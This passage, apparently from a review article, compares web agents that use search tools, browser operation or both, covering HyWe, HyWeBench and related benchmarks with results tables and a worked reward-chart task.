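6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until the model answers. At the step limit, answering is the only option left.

When the input passes about 131,000 tokens, the program shortens the history by cutting older results to their first 600 characters and dropping their reasoning and screenshots until the input is down to about 65,000 tokens.

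HyWe's model can switch between search tools and browser operation in the middle of a task, in either direction, and it keeps a record of which searches failed and which pages it reached. The fallback pipelines in AssistantBench pass on only the question. HyWe's shared history can also carry over a mistake, such as the wrong website, whereas a fallback model starts fresh. Cai and colleagues tested their design only as a whole, so the value of the shared history is unknown.

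### What search tools can reach

To find out which facts require a browser, Cai and colleagues had an agent operate 1,110 websites while a second model recorded facts from them, such as prices and the number of results left after filtering. A search agent then tried to recover each fact within a fixed budget. It recovered 40% and failed on 31%. The researchers attribute 18 of those 31 points to facts that depend on interaction and 13 to limits of the search test, where a better search agent might have succeeded.

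They dropped the remaining 29% or so as unstable or unreliable. Among the facts they kept, search recovered 56% and only 25% depended on interaction. The 25% is probably too low for the web as a whole, because the dropped facts include ones that change often, and live pages are most useful for finding those.

Cai and colleagues also ran 100 tasks from InSTA, a large collection of website tasks, once with a search agent and once with a browser-operating agent. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved. A language model helped sort the tasks by what they require.

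| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved by search | Solved by operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 52 | 43 | 35 |
| Interacting with a page | 43 | 15 | 24 |
| Unclear | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 62 |

The search agent and the operation agent solved almost the same number of tasks, 60 and 62, but only 44 of these were solved by both. The search agent solved 16 that the operation agent did not, and the operation agent solved 18 that the search agent did not. An agent that always picked the right tools would therefore have solved 78, which supports combining them more strongly than either total does.

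Search was much faster. It solved 29 tasks within four steps, 26 of them lookups, while browser operation solved only six. On the 44 tasks that both agents solved, operation used a median of 1.9 times as many steps and 9.0 times as many tokens. On those with timings, it took a median of 6.3 times as long. Tokens probably rose more than steps because each browser action returns a screenshot.

In 12 of the 16 tasks that only the search agent solved, it skipped the site's menus by opening a deep link or writing the search settings into the URL. The browsing agent mostly failed these 16 tasks by misreading a page or by looping and giving up. In the 18 tasks that only the browsing agent solved, the search agent most often failed because it couldn't reach the page state that held the answer or because it took an answer from a different website.

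Failed searches also used few tokens, with a median of 22% of those used by the successful browser run on the same task. If every task had the median token ratios, trying search first on the 62 tasks that browser operation solved would use about 43% of the tokens needed to operate a browser on all of them. This saving depends on the agent noticing that its search has failed. The test doesn't show whether either agent would notice, because each had to stay in one mode.

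The task selection favored the browsing agent, since the researchers left out tasks it had failed mainly because a website blocked bots. Such blocking is common on the live web.

### The same model with different tools

HyWeBench tests how one model performs with either set of tools or both. People wrote its 100 tasks and a checklist for each, with 5.6 items on average. Of the 556 items, 309 require information and 247 require an operation, such as setting a filter or filling in a form. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes every item. The first four rows below use the same untrained 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

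| Version | Tasks solved | Information items | Operation items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mode only | 7% | 73.8% | 15.8% |
| Operation mode only | 26% | 57.6% | 47.8% |
| All tools under one prompt | 11% | 36.9% | 15.8% |
| Both modes, with switching | 28% | 74.8% | 43.7% |
| Both modes, after training | 47% | 82.2% | 68.8% |

With search tools alone, the model completed almost three quarters of the information items but solved only seven tasks, since every task includes at least one operation. It completed some operation items because the checklists specify only the result, so an agent that opens a URL that already contains the right filter gets the same credit as one that sets the filter by clicking.

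Compared with operation mode alone, switching added about 53 information items, lost about 10 operation items and solved two more tasks. Each version ran only once, so a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The untrained model switched modes in only 40 of the 100 tasks.

Giving the model all the tools under one prompt worked much worse than switching between modes, and the gap of 17 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Switching can't explain most of the gap, however, because operation mode alone scored 26%. The single-mode versions shared HyWe's focused instructions and short list of tools, which probably account for most of the difference. The model with all the tools completed only half as many information items as the model with search tools alone.

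### Making a reward chart

In one HyWeBench task, the agent must use an online builder to make a Pirates-themed reward chart with certain behaviors for a boy named Leo, and report the final step for generating it. The task's checklist has seven items.

With search tools only, the untrained model couldn't operate the builder and described it instead, which earned four of the seven items. With a browser only, it followed the site's menus to the wrong builder, Track Me Reward Charts, which has four themes. It tried the theme menu, concluded that no Pirates theme existed, and finished with five items after 36 steps. A search would have shown that another builder on the site, Reward Me Charts, has the theme.

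When one prompt included all the tools, the model switched between searching and browsing five times in ten steps. It stopped writing out its reasoning after the first step, never opened the builder and completed two items.

The trained model found the builder with the Pirates theme in seven steps in search mode. It then switched to the browser and used 17 actions to enter the name, choose the theme, tick the behaviors and generate the chart. It completed all seven items in 26 steps. Before training, the model gathered the same information under the same framework but never switched, and it completed only three items, fewer than in either mode alone. This comparison is based on a single run of one task.

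### What training changed

The training examples came from an automated pipeline. One model wrote tasks that require switching modes, such as looking up the high-speed rail station nearest to a French town and then mapping the drive there. As an agent worked on each task, another model compared its progress with a hidden plan and allowed a switch only when the current part was finished. The pipeline ran 25,662 tasks and kept 3,735 runs, about 15%. Cai and colleagues then added 7,000 search-only runs from another project.

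After training, the model switched modes in 99 of the 100 HyWeBench tasks, an average of 2.1 times per task, and its success rate rose from 28% to 47%. Better use of switching is one possible cause. The model may also have become better at operating pages, since it completed 68.8% of the operation items, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model with only a browser. Its BrowseComp score rose from 59.2% to 74.6% even though it rarely switched there, which shows that training improved its searching too. Running the trained model in each mode alone would show how much of the 47% depends on switching, but the study doesn't include that test.

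Two far larger models did nearly as well in HyWe without this training. Kimi-K3 solved 46% of the tasks and Qwen3.8-Max 44%, and each switched between search tools and the browser on just over half of them. Among agents specialized for one kind of tool, the best search agent, XYZ-Aquila-mini, solved 22%, and the best browser agent, Fara-7B, solved 13%. But Fara-7B is a much smaller model, and the untrained Qwen model beat both with a browser alone, so these results don't show that search is better for these tasks.

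### What HyWeBench favors

Every HyWeBench task includes an operation, so the benchmark favors agents that can use a browser, and hybrids most of all. On the InSTA tasks, which were not written to require both skills, search and operation performed almost equally well. How much a hybrid helps a user depends on how many of that user's tasks resemble the reward chart task.

The judge, Kimi-K3, is another weakness. It reads the record of each run and decides which items the agent completed, but it is also one of the models being compared and helped produce HyWe's training data. A task fails if any item fails, so small judging errors add up. If the judge were wrong on 2% of items, about 11% of tasks would contain at least one wrong verdict. HyWe's one-task lead over Kimi-K3 is therefore too small to show that HyWe is better.

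HyWeBench has no closed-book score. A closed-book model would solve almost nothing under the benchmark's rules, because it can't change a page and the judge checks the record of the run for evidence. Comparing the model's answers on the 309 information items with reference answers would show how many of those items need a search.

*BearCubs* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) did include closed-book models. Of its 111 short-answer questions, 55 require images, video, audio or live interaction, such as playing a web game. The table shows accuracy for some of the systems.

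| System | All questions | Text | Multimedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, closed-book | 8.1% | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one Google search | 1.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 36.0% | 60.7% | 10.9% |
| OpenAI Operator | 23.4% | 33.9% | 12.7% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 65.8% | 76.8% | 54.5% |
| People | 84.7% | 83.6% | 85.7% |

With search results added, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower mainly because it left 93 of the questions unanswered. Its precision hardly changed, from about 10% closed-book to 11% with search. Memory explains very little of the agents' scores here, unlike on AssistantBench.

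Deep Research, which searches and reads but can't operate a browser, beat Operator by 27 points on the text questions. The two scored almost the same on the multimedia questions, where the researchers found that Deep Research had guessed its correct answers. They had also removed 13 multimedia questions that text-based agents could solve, mostly because Deep Research had bypassed the intended interaction. Its low multimedia score therefore partly reflects how they chose the questions. ChatGPT Agent did far better on both types of question, but the researchers tested it about five months after Operator, so newer models may explain some of its lead.

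### How the choice of tasks changes the result

Benchmarks for browser operation can contain many tasks that a search tool can mostly handle. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a simple agent that writes one Google query and opens a result to look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager, a popular test of browser agents. On the researchers' own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, it solved 22%, including about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

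These results help explain HyWe's scores on the same two benchmarks. The trained model reached 88.3% on WebVoyager and 59.0% on Online-Mind2Web. It started each task in the browser, but switched to search and never went back in 71% of WebVoyager runs and 48% of Online-Mind2Web runs. One WebVoyager task is to name the company that supplies the data for BBC News's market data section, which the BBC discontinued in 2024. A browser agent clicked around the site for 100 steps without finding it, while HyWe searched at once and found the answer, Morningstar, in eight steps.

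Searching was the right way to get the answer, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well an agent operates a browser, so Xue and colleagues told their agents not to use Google. Operator's 61% in their study and HyWe's 59.0% were therefore measured under different rules.

The ranking can also depend on whether answers change over time. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 long research tasks that require agents to cite their sources. ChatGPT Search completed 6% of the tasks, Operator 10% and OpenAI Deep Research 28%. People completed 54% of a sample of 30 tasks. ChatGPT Search and Operator both scored 26% with partial credit, but Operator took almost ten minutes per task and ChatGPT Search took less than one.

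Most systems did worse on the 57 tasks whose answers change, such as whether a hotel has a room on a certain date, than on the rest, but Operator did about as well or better. Operator sometimes lost credit because it reached the right page but cited a slightly wrong URL, so the gap between it and Deep Research would probably be smaller on a test without citations.

### Other ways to combine tools

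Some websites offer an API, a set of commands that programs can use to request data or make changes without opening a page. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared agents that used APIs, a browser or both. They ran GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark that uses private copies of several kinds of website.

| Agent | All tasks | GitLab | Store administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 14.8% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
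| API only | 29.2% | 43.9% | 20.3% |
| Both | 38.9% | 44.4% | 41.2% |

Adding a browser hardly helped on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, where the API already covers most tasks. It doubled the score for store administration, where the API has gaps. For example, one store task was to delete a product's negative reviews. The API had no command for this, and finding the product by browsing took too many steps. The agent that could use both got the product's address from the API and deleted the reviews in the browser.

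The combined agent failed one GitLab task because it only browsed, although a single API request would have been enough. The untrained HyWe model made the same kind of error with the reward chart by never leaving search mode.

Combining search tools and a browser without separate modes can work with a stronger model. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna both and tested it on 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On WideSearch, which asks for tables of facts from many websites, it scored 66.0%, against an average of 65.8% for search agents. On WebArena-Verified, a revised WebArena, it scored 74.0%, against an average of 54.7% for browser agents. Web search probably didn't cause that gain, because search engines don't index WebArena's private sites. Reading pages as clean text may have helped, as may other differences between the agent programs.

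The combination raised the average cost of a model call by 272% on WideSearch and 103% on WebArena-Verified, partly because the agent kept reading the same page both as plain text and in the browser's format. The difference in cost per task also depends on how many calls each agent made.

Kim and colleagues then tried to remove the need for two formats. Their program, Web$hell, converts each page once into a searchable set of files where each piece of text and each control has its own address. For example, an agent can search a saved page for "Set status" and get the reference it needs to open that menu.

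On the full benchmarks, Web$hell scored 78.2% on WideSearch and 67.9% on WebArena-Verified. A hybrid that stored the text and browser versions of pages separately scored 73.8% and 57.8%. An agent that saved pages only as cleaned text scored 74.5% on WideSearch, slightly above that hybrid, but only 26.4% on WebArena-Verified, probably because cleaned text often leaves out buttons and input fields.
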